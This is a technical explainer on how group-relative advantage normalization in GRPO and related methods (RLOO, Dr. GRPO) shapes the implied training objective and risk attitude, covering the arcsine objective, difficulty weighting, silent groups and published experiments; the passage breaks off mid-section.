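# Risk attitudes induced by group-relative advantage normalization in the reinforcement learning of language models

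## How group-based training scores an answer, and what a risk attitude means here

Group-relative advantage normalization is a step in the reinforcement learning of large language models. The model answers one prompt several times, and a checker or a second model scores the answers. The training software then rates each answer by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with positive ratings more likely and those with negative ratings less likely. The step became common through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

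Two ways of answering can earn the same average score even though one's scores vary more than the other's. A training rule that favors either the steadier or the more variable one has something like an attitude to risk. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average score favors neither, but dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by the length of the answer and discarding some groups can each change what training favors.

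### From a score to an update

The language model being trained is a *policy*, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The *reward* $r$ is the score a response receives. It can come from a program that compares the final answer with a reference solution, from a reward model (a network that predicts human judgments), or from an environment such as a set of software tests. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the average over all the responses the policy might give, weighted by their probabilities.

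Nobody can list all those responses, so trainers estimate from samples. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises expected reward fastest, and a standard identity expresses it as an average over sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a response and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

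Raw rewards work poorly as weights. If a checker gives 10 points for a right answer and 9 for a wrong one, REINFORCE strengthens whichever answer it samples, and the one-point difference shows only after many samples. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward $r$ and weight the response by the difference $r - b$, called the *advantage*. A positive advantage reinforces the response and a negative one discourages it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against reading the baseline as a penalty or as extra reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the response, it reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing the estimate's average direction.

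A good baseline is close to the policy's expected reward on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual method before GRPO, trains a separate value model to predict this expected reward. The value model is typically about as large as the policy.

### Answers as each other's baseline

A method that takes less computation is to sample several responses to the same prompt and use them as references for one another. These responses form a *group* of size $G$. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this method to train a model on the travelling salesman problem, planning short round trips through 20 points, and reported that it reached the same performance with less data. The idea predates their paper. *ARMS* (2021) traces it to Salimans and Knowles in 2014 as well as to Kool's paper, while *Estimating Gradients for Discrete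 Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) credits Mnih and Rezende in 2016.

The method now goes by the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), because each response's baseline is the mean reward of all the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

The update averages $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the group. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to training language models on human preferences. PPO treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. Ahmadian's team argued that this is unnecessary when the reward arrives only for the finished text, and treated the whole response as one action. They also doubted that PPO's added complexity is justified, since it may keep four models in memory at once and a pretrained model gives much less noisy gradients than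 the randomly initialized networks PPO was built for. In their tests, plain policy-gradient training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO also outperformed PPO.

GRPO appeared in the same month, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues. They too wanted to get rid of the value model, and they too took the baseline from the group. Their advantage, however, includes a division:

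$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is the *normalized advantage*. Without the division, $r_i - \mu$ is the *mean-centered advantage*. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes a term $\ell_{i,t}$, and the average of these terms is the response's contribution $J_i$:

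$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad J_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|} .$$

GRPO maximizes the expected average of $J_i$ over the group, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO inherits the clipping from PPO. It removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band, which keeps any one batch of samples from moving the policy too far. At the first update after sampling every ratio equals 1, the clip does nothing, and the objective's gradient reduces to the advantage-weighted sum of REINFORCE, apart from the factor $1/|y_i|$. The advantage and the clipped loss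 are thus separate choices, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, and a trainer can change one and keep the other.

Shao's team sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the algorithm famous. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and, for mathematics and code, replaced the reward model with fixed rules that check the answer and its format. This training alone, without human demonstrations, raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The objective in that report still divides by the standard deviation but not by length.

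Two months after R1, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued from the policy gradient that neither division belongs in the objective. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the mean-centered advantage,

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \mu ,$$

and replaces the division by $|y_i|$ with division by a constant, the same for all responses.

### One group of eight

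For example, a policy might answer a mathematics question eight times, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

Under RLOO, if an answer is correct, one of the other seven is also correct, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 6/7, or +0.857. If an answer is wrong, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is −2/7, or −0.286. Under GRPO, the advantage is $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ for a correct answer and $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$ for a wrong one.

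| Estimator | Advantage | Each of the 2 correct answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without baseline | reward | +1 | 0 |
| RLOO | reward minus mean of the other seven | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Dr. GRPO | reward minus mean of all eight | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | the same, divided by 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage GRPO assigns to an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct and on the share $p$ of correct answers. A correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, a general form that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) quotes from Mroueh (2025).

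In the last three rows of the table, a correct answer weighs three times as much as a wrong one. Within this single group, dividing by $\sigma$ only multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, 2.31. A group with four correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its factor is 2. The division matters when we compare groups or when rewards take more than two values.

Software can compute the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G$ or by $G-1$ before taking the square root. The figures above use $G$; with $G-1$ the advantages would be +1.62 and −0.54. If all eight answers had been wrong, or all eight right, the standard deviation would be zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is then zero. Such a *silent group* contributes nothing to the update from rewards.

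### Why the group baseline is neutral

A baseline taken from the other answers changes with every group, so it may seem that it could tilt the update. It does not, on average. The contribution of the RLOO baseline to the expected update for answer $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big].$$

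The average of the product splits into a product of averages because $b_i$ depends only on the other answers, and the policy samples each answer independently. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the argument in this form. The second factor is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0 .$$

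The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so pushing every response up equally leaves those probabilities unchanged.

The group mean $\mu$ in GRPO and Dr. GRPO is a little different, since it includes the answer's own reward. The independence argument therefore does not apply to it directly. A short piece of algebra closes the gap, which Liu and colleagues give in an appendix and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state as a proposition. The sum of all rewards in the group is $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$. Dividing by $G$ gives the mean, and so

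$$r_i - \mu = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The mean-centered advantage is the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$. In the group of eight, the factor is 7/8, which turns 0.857 into 0.75 and −0.286 into −0.25. Including an answer in its own average therefore shrinks its advantage slightly, by the same proportion whether the answer was good or bad. The shrinkage is about 6% with 16 answers and under 2% with 64. If all groups are the same size, a slightly higher learning rate (which sets the step size) makes up for it.

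The result also holds when rewards depend partly on chance. Outcomes are *independent* if chance affects each response separately, as when each answer runs its own noisy test, and *shared* if one chance event is used to score the whole group, as when eight forecasts concern the same experiment. A shared outcome links the rewards but does not influence which responses the policy wrote, so the baseline still contributes zero for each possible outcome and therefore on average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives the factor $(G-1)/G$ for this case and classifies RLOO as unbiased, GRPO without division by the standard deviation as proportional to an unbiased estimate, and GRPO with it as biased.

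The proof does not cover dividing by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the rewards, including the answer's own. It also differs from group to group, so no single learning rate can have the same effect. This analysis concerns the average update from fresh samples. When a trainer reuses older samples, clipping can add its own bias.

### What published recipes use

Many of the open projects that tried to reproduce R1 adopted GRPO. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it for Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and DeepScaleR, among others. DeepSeek has also kept using GRPO, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes measures the company added for stability. One of them drops answers with negative advantage once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them. Because it applies only to answers with negative advantage, this measure is another way that training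 in practice can depart from the plain expected gradient.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for different domains with GRPO, keeping the hyperparameters "closely aligned" with its earlier work. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The second stage uses no group advantage, so any risk attitude induced by GRPO reaches the final model only through the specialists.

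The account of specialist training does not give the advantage formula. "Hyperparameters" ordinarily means settings such as the learning rate, so their similarity to older ones does not establish whether the specialists' rewards were still divided by the standard deviation, or their losses by response length. The algorithm's name does not establish this either. For example, *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, names GRPO as its base algorithm but defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

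A published formula may differ from the code that implements it. PPO's objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all five did. Identifying the estimator used to train a model therefore requires both the formula and the code, and V4's description of specialist training includes neither.

### Risk attitudes, of rules and of models

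Consider a choice between 50 points for certain and a coin toss for 100 points or nothing. Both are worth 50 on average. Someone *risk-neutral* ranks options by expected reward alone and is indifferent between these two. Someone *risk-averse* marks down the option whose reward is more spread out, takes the 50, and might settle for a certain 45. Someone *risk-seeking* marks it up, and might turn down a certain 55 for the toss. A simple way to express all three is to rank options by

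$$\text{mean reward} - \lambda \times \text{variance of reward},$$

where $\lambda$ is zero for the neutral attitude, positive for the averse and negative for the seeking one.

The same lottery can occur within a single prompt. Suppose the policy can give a safe answer that always earns 0.5 or a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. Whatever mixture of the two the rest of the group contains, its expected mean is 0.5, so the expected RLOO advantage is zero for both answers. Individual updates vary with the gamble's outcome, but on average they favor neither answer. Now suppose the safe answer earns 0.55 and the policy chooses each answer half the time. The rest of the group then has an expected mean of 0.525, so the expected advantage is +0.025 for the safe answer and −0.025 for the gamble. These expected advantages depend only on the mean rewards, so RLOO and the mean-centered advantage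 are risk-neutral. The normalized advantage is not guaranteed to be risk-neutral, and whether it favors or disfavors risk depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

This is the training rule's attitude toward reward, which is distinct from the choices the trained model makes when a user offers it a gamble. If RLOO trains a model to pick between bets, with the square root of the money won as its reward, a certain 50 dollars earns 7.07 and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing earns 5 on average. The rule is neutral about reward, but it will produce a model that is risk-averse about money. Conversely, a rule that favors long shots while a model practices mathematics may or may not affect the advice the model gives about insurance. Finding out takes an experiment on the trained model, because the answer can't be derived from the algebra of advantages.

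"Risk" can also refer to different quantities within training. One is the *success rate* $p$, the probability that the current policy answers a given prompt correctly, as it varies across prompts. For example, one policy might solve each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50%, so a rule that maximizes average success scores them equally. A rule that gives some prompts more weight than others may score them differently, and dividing by $\sigma$ sets such weights.

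A risk attitude can also apply to the reward across responses to a single prompt. If scoring is right-or-wrong, with rewards of only 1 and 0, an answer's chance of success determines both the mean and the variance of its reward, so two answers with the same mean cannot differ in variance. Risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking judges would therefore all rank the answer with the best chance of success first. A lottery in the ordinary sense needs at least three reward levels, such as a large gain, a modest certain payment and nothing.

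Suppose two wrong answers to the same question both earn zero, one in 100 tokens and the other in 1,000. The original form of GRPO divides by length, so it discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. This effect of length does not involve a lottery.

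## Right-or-wrong rewards: how much weight easy and hard questions get

When every reward is 1 or 0, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets relative to the others, but it does not change which of a question's answers are favored by training. Over many questions, this reweighting amounts to a different training objective.

### From a division to an objective

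Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on one prompt. With rewards of 1 and 0, $p$ is also the expected reward, so the policy gradient for that prompt is $\nabla_\theta\, p$. Suppose the group is so large that its mean reward is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update under the mean-centered advantage is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p ,$$

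since the baseline contributes nothing on average. Averaged over the prompts $x$ in the training set, this is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$, the average success rate.

GRPO divides by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This number is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it comes out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

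The objective behind this update is a function $h(p)$ whose gradient is the right-hand side. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta\, h(p) = h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, so $h$ must have the derivative $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ does:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

With large groups, GRPO therefore climbs $\mathbb{E}_x[2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}]$, while RLOO and Dr. GRPO's mean-centered advantage climb $\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$.

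Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the result this way. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reached it independently in the same month and describe GRPO as RLOO applied to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The derivation leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and assumes one update per batch of fresh answers.

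Statisticians have long used the same curve, the arcsine transform, to even out the noise in observed proportions. This noise is largest when the true proportion is near one half and small when it is near 0 or 1. After the transform, the noise is about the same everywhere. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

### Evening out below one half, polishing above it

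The derivative $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the weight GRPO gives to a small gain in a prompt's success rate. It is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 3.33 at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and 10.05 at $p = 0.01$ or $0.99$. Under the mean-centered advantage, the weight is 1 at every success rate. Only the ratios between prompts matter, since the learning rate can absorb a common factor. In the large-group limit, GRPO gives a gain on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time about five times the weight of an equal gain on a prompt it solves half the time.

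This weighting is an attitude to risk if we treat drawing a random prompt as a lottery whose prize is the policy's success rate on that prompt. Below $p = 0.5$ the arcsine curve is concave (it flattens as $p$ rises), so even success rates score higher than uneven ones with the same average. Two prompts with success rates of 20% score 0.93 on average, while one at 0% and another at 40% score 0.68. Above $p = 0.5$ the curve is convex (it steepens as $p$ rises), so uneven success rates score higher. Two prompts at 80% score 2.21 on average, while one at 60% and another at 100% score 2.46. A mean-centered method scores both options equally in each comparison because their average success rates are the same.

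GRPO is thus risk-averse across hard prompts and risk-seeking across easy ones. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time scores $\pi/2$, the same as a policy that always solves one and never the other, because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint and the two tendencies cancel exactly.

With right-or-wrong rewards, normalization doesn't make the policy prefer cautious or daring answers to a given question. On a single prompt, the arcsine objective always increases with $p$, so normalization makes the update longer without changing its direction. Davis and Recht add that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the true maximum, would answer every question correctly with certainty under either objective. The choice of objective matters when training stops short of that, or when the model can improve on some questions only by getting worse at others.

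The penalty for drifting from a reference model is an exception, because its effect depends on the size of the reward term. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with this penalty and without clipping, assuming that each round of training finds the best possible policy. In his solution, the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the reference model's log-odds plus $1/(\beta\sigma)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ comes from the previous round. (He adds a small constant to the variance to keep this finite.) If the advantages are mean-centered but not divided by $\sigma$, the same calculation adds only $1/\beta$. Since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, dividing by it in effect at least halves the penalty, and weakens it much further on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

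Mroueh also observes that GRPO mainly reinforces correct answers when $p$ is low and mainly discourages wrong ones when $p$ is high. This would happen even without dividing by the standard deviation, because a correct answer's advantage is $(1-p)/p$ times as large in magnitude as a wrong answer's either way.

### What a single group contributes

Real groups have eight or sixteen answers, and the software divides by the standard deviation of those answers because it does not know the true $p$. Bay and Yearick work out what one such group contributes. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, with $0 < k < G$. Write $u$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the correct answers and $v$ for its average over the wrong ones. The group's standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a correct answer's advantage is $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and a wrong one's is $-k/(G\sigma)$.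 Averaging the weighted directions over the group gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,u \;-\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,v = \sigma\,(u - v),$$

because $k(G-k)/G^2$ equals $\sigma^2$.

The update is the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, times a contrast between right and wrong answers. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. These sum to 3.46, and dividing by 8 gives 0.433, the standard deviation. Without dividing the advantages by $\sigma$, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.1875. This holds exactly for any group size and any number of parameters, provided the rewards are 0 or 1 and the update is the first one after sampling.

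The identity helps reconcile two opposite complaints about GRPO. Liu and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. *MCPO* (2026) objects that its weight peaks at a success rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, which neglects most of the training prompts. The two papers measure weight against different standards. The multiplier on the contrast is $\sigma$ under GRPO and $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO. Both peak at an even split, but $\sigma^2$ falls faster. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier is 66% of an evenly split group's under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives lopsided groups more weight than maximizing the average success rate requires, but less than it gives evenly split groups.

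*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, confuses the size of individual advantages with the weight of the whole group. It says GRPO gives larger advantages to a group split seven to one than to an evenly split group. That is true only of the one odd answer, whose advantage has a size of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split. The other seven have advantages of size 0.38, and the group as a whole moves the policy less for a given contrast.

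The identity also shows why the weight of 10 at a 1% success rate does not occur in practice. The true standard deviation at $p = 0.01$ is about 0.1, but the observed standard deviation in a group of eight is either zero or at least 0.33, so the software never divides by 0.1. At this success rate, 92% of groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the update. In most of the others, the software divides by 0.33. Davis and Recht give a formula for the exact objective at any group size, which yields the weights in the last column below for $G = 8$.

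| Success rate | Average success (RLOO) | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 |

With eight answers, the weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, which is 1.43 times its value at a success rate of one half. The curve is still concave below one half and convex above it, but it is much closer to a straight line than the arcsine is. Larger groups bring it nearer to the arcsine. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update reaches 95% of its large-group size with 11 answers at $p = 0.5$ and with 69 at $p = 0.05$.

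Changing the group size in GRPO therefore changes the objective, including how much hard questions count, even if the trainer only meant to reduce noise. With a leave-one-out baseline, the average update is the same for every group size. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this baseline in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, so they can choose the group size purely to reduce noise, balancing answers per prompt against prompts per batch.

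### How much of the training signal moves

The effect on a whole training set depends on how many of its questions are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick estimated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem over 64 attempts. They compared each problem's share of the total update when contributions are proportional to $p(1-p)$, as with mean-centering, and when they are proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as with GRPO in large groups. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update under the first rule and 24.7% under the second. The share going to problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

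This calculation uses one model's fixed success rates and involves no training. It also counts only the multiplier on the contrast and assumes the contrast itself has the same length for every problem, which may not be true of a language model.

The second test simulated training on 6,000 prompts. The policy for each prompt was a single adjustable number that set its probability of success, starting from a value drawn from Big-Math. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, extreme prompts accounted for 17.0% of the total size of GRPO's updates and 14.3% of Dr. GRPO's. The gap is 2.7 percentage points, compared with almost eleven in the large-group calculation. It is smaller because, on extreme prompts, most groups of eight give every answer the same reward and so produce no update. In the remaining groups, the observed standard deviation is large enough that dividing by it adds little weight.

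The choice still affected the hardest prompts. For the quarter with the lowest initial success rates, GRPO raised the average to 99% and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Some of that lead may come from faster learning, because dividing by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not hold back another. The simulation therefore confirms the calculated weights, but it can't show whether giving more weight to very easy and very hard questions reduces a language model's accuracy on others.

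### Bias or step size

Liu and colleagues named the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that trainers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, so all questions in the batch are scaled by the same factor. Computing a separate standard deviation for each question gives each one its own weight in the objective as a side effect of the normalization.

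Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. Gradient ascent follows the local slope, so steps should be shorter where the slope changes quickly and can be longer where it changes little. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a question's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Over a whole step, during which $p$ may shift, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the quantity by which GRPO divides. On this account, very easy and very hard questions get longer steps because longer steps are safe there.

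Their main theorem compares how quickly the gradient for a question shrinks toward zero with and without the division. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The policy is log-linear: the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant.
- The features of different questions are orthogonal, so an update on one question leaves the policy's answers to all others unchanged.
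- Training uses the exact gradient and the true variance, with no sampling noise, and a known bound limits each question's standard deviation at each step.

Under these conditions, GRPO's guarantee equals plain policy gradient's multiplied by 2.5 times the average, over questions and steps, of the assumed bounds on the standard deviation. GRPO's guarantee is better when that average is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. The guarantee limits only how slow training can be, so a better one does not prove that training will be faster in any particular case. In the team's runs, the condition for GRPO's better guarantee held from early on, including during a period when all the methods performed alike.

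The experiments carry more weight than the theorem. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with groups of eight and three random seeds. They compared dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. Every method ran at the learning rate that suited the undivided version best. The final accuracies were:

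| Problems | Group's σ | Batch's σ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easier part | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| GSM8K, harder part | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |

Comparing the first two columns is most informative, because a batch-wide division rescales all questions alike. Reweighting individual questions can explain only the difference between these columns, which is 1.1 to 2.6 points. Results in them varied between seeds by 0.4 to 1.3 points, so the gain on the harder GSM8K problems is tentative and the gain on MATH is somewhat firmer.

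The timing fits a step-size effect. The methods' results overlapped for the first 100 iterations. On the harder problems, GRPO then led the undivided version by about 7 points at iteration 300 and about 3 at iteration 500. This pattern would appear if GRPO only learned faster and both methods eventually reached the same performance, but the runs were too short to show whether the gap would have closed.

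With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depended on the training questions. After training on the harder levels of MATH, the version that divides by the group's standard deviation scored about 6 points higher than the undivided version on AMC, a separate set of competition problems, but this was a single run on a small test. With training questions of which the model could already solve 68%, three seeds gave 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without, a difference well within the noise. Few of those questions still produced an update, and the ones that did were of similar difficulty. With groups of eight, the factor $1/\sigma$ also ranges only from 2 to 3, so one question that produces an update can get at most 1.5 times the weight of another.

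*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in 80-step runs of a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. The gaps were no larger than the spread between seeds. Eighty steps would fall within the early period in which Ge and colleagues saw no difference.

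None of this refutes the objection of Liu and colleagues, which matters when an update on one question affects another. The theorem assumes that this never happens. Under that assumption, every question's success rate can rise to 100% without lowering the others, so average success and the arcsine objective have the same maximum and differ only in how fast training reaches it. When improving on one question lowers success on another, the weights determine which questions the model does worse on. Ge and colleagues checked their assumption by measuring the angles between different questions' gradients, which were close to orthogonal at the start and became increasingly coupled during training. The step-size defense therefore weakens, and the charge of bias becomes more serious, as training goes on.

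Ge and colleagues also offer a method, IS-GRPO, that mostly avoids the dilemma by letting a trainer keep the adaptive step without adopting the arcsine objective. It still divides by each question's standard deviation, but it draws questions with probability proportional to that deviation. A question that the policy solves 1% of the time is drawn rarely but gets a large update when it is. In the exact version the two effects cancel, and the average update points along the gradient of average success, as with a mean-centered method. On the set that was already largely solved, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, a point above the undivided version. Much of that small gain probably comes from no longer spending computation on solved questions.

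Davis and Recht take neither side, writing that they "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity", which is the plain success rate. Other common procedures imply other curves. For instance, averaging only over the correct answers in a large group maximizes approximately $\log p$, which is concave throughout and puts still more emphasis on hard questions. Davis and Recht compare choosing a curve to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

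Their position is the right default for the objective, and it is compatible with both of the others. If the goal is the highest average accuracy on a fixed mix of questions, and the model cannot master them all, the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues describe is a real distortion and mean-centering is the safer choice. If the model can learn nearly everything in the set and the questions vary widely in difficulty, the division mostly affects training speed, and the evidence at 1.5 billion parameters favors keeping it. A trainer may also want hard questions to count for more than their share of the average. The arcsine is an odd way to do that, since it gives a question the model gets right 99% of the time the same extra weight as one it gets right 1% of the time.

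## Rare correct answers and the variety of a model's outputs

A question affects training only when its group contains both right and wrong answers. On hard questions most groups are all wrong, so training seldom reinforces the correct answers that the policy rarely finds. Critics of group-relative training suspect that this makes a model's outputs less varied. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are only part of the explanation.

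### How often a group is silent

If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and writes its $G$ answers independently, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a silent group is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

With eight answers per group, the chance that all of them receive the same reward is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$. *Where Groups Split* (2026) shows that the squared mean-centered advantages in a group sum to $(G-1)\,p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.33 at $p = 0.05$. Two thirds of the groups contribute nothing to that average and the rest contribute about 0.99 each, so a hard question produces a learning signal infrequently, but a larger one than the average suggests.

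Bay and Yearick averaged the formula over the success rates recorded for Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, as would 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43%. On 11.2% of the problems, the model had the same result in all 64 attempts.

Applying the formula to a single average success rate can badly underestimate the share of silent groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that about 65% of groups were silent, where this calculation gives 9% to 10%. Differences in difficulty widen the gap, since easy questions produce groups of all correct answers and hard questions produce groups of all wrong ones. Errors that the checker repeats across a group may widen it further.

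These figures describe a fixed policy. In a GRPO run on the MATH problem set with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded a silent rate of 59% overall, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that the rate strongly predicted stalled training and final performance in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

### Credit in the groups that remain

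*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean-centered advantage $r_i - \mu$ with the value it estimates, $r_i - p$, in groups that are not silent. On a question with $p < 1/2$, leaving out silent groups mostly removes all-wrong ones, so the remaining groups have an average success rate above $p$. The baseline $\mu$ is therefore too high on average, and the advantage too low. On a question with $p > 1/2$, the error has the opposite sign. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the mean of every group that is not silent exceeds $p$, because even one correct answer gives a mean of $1/G$.

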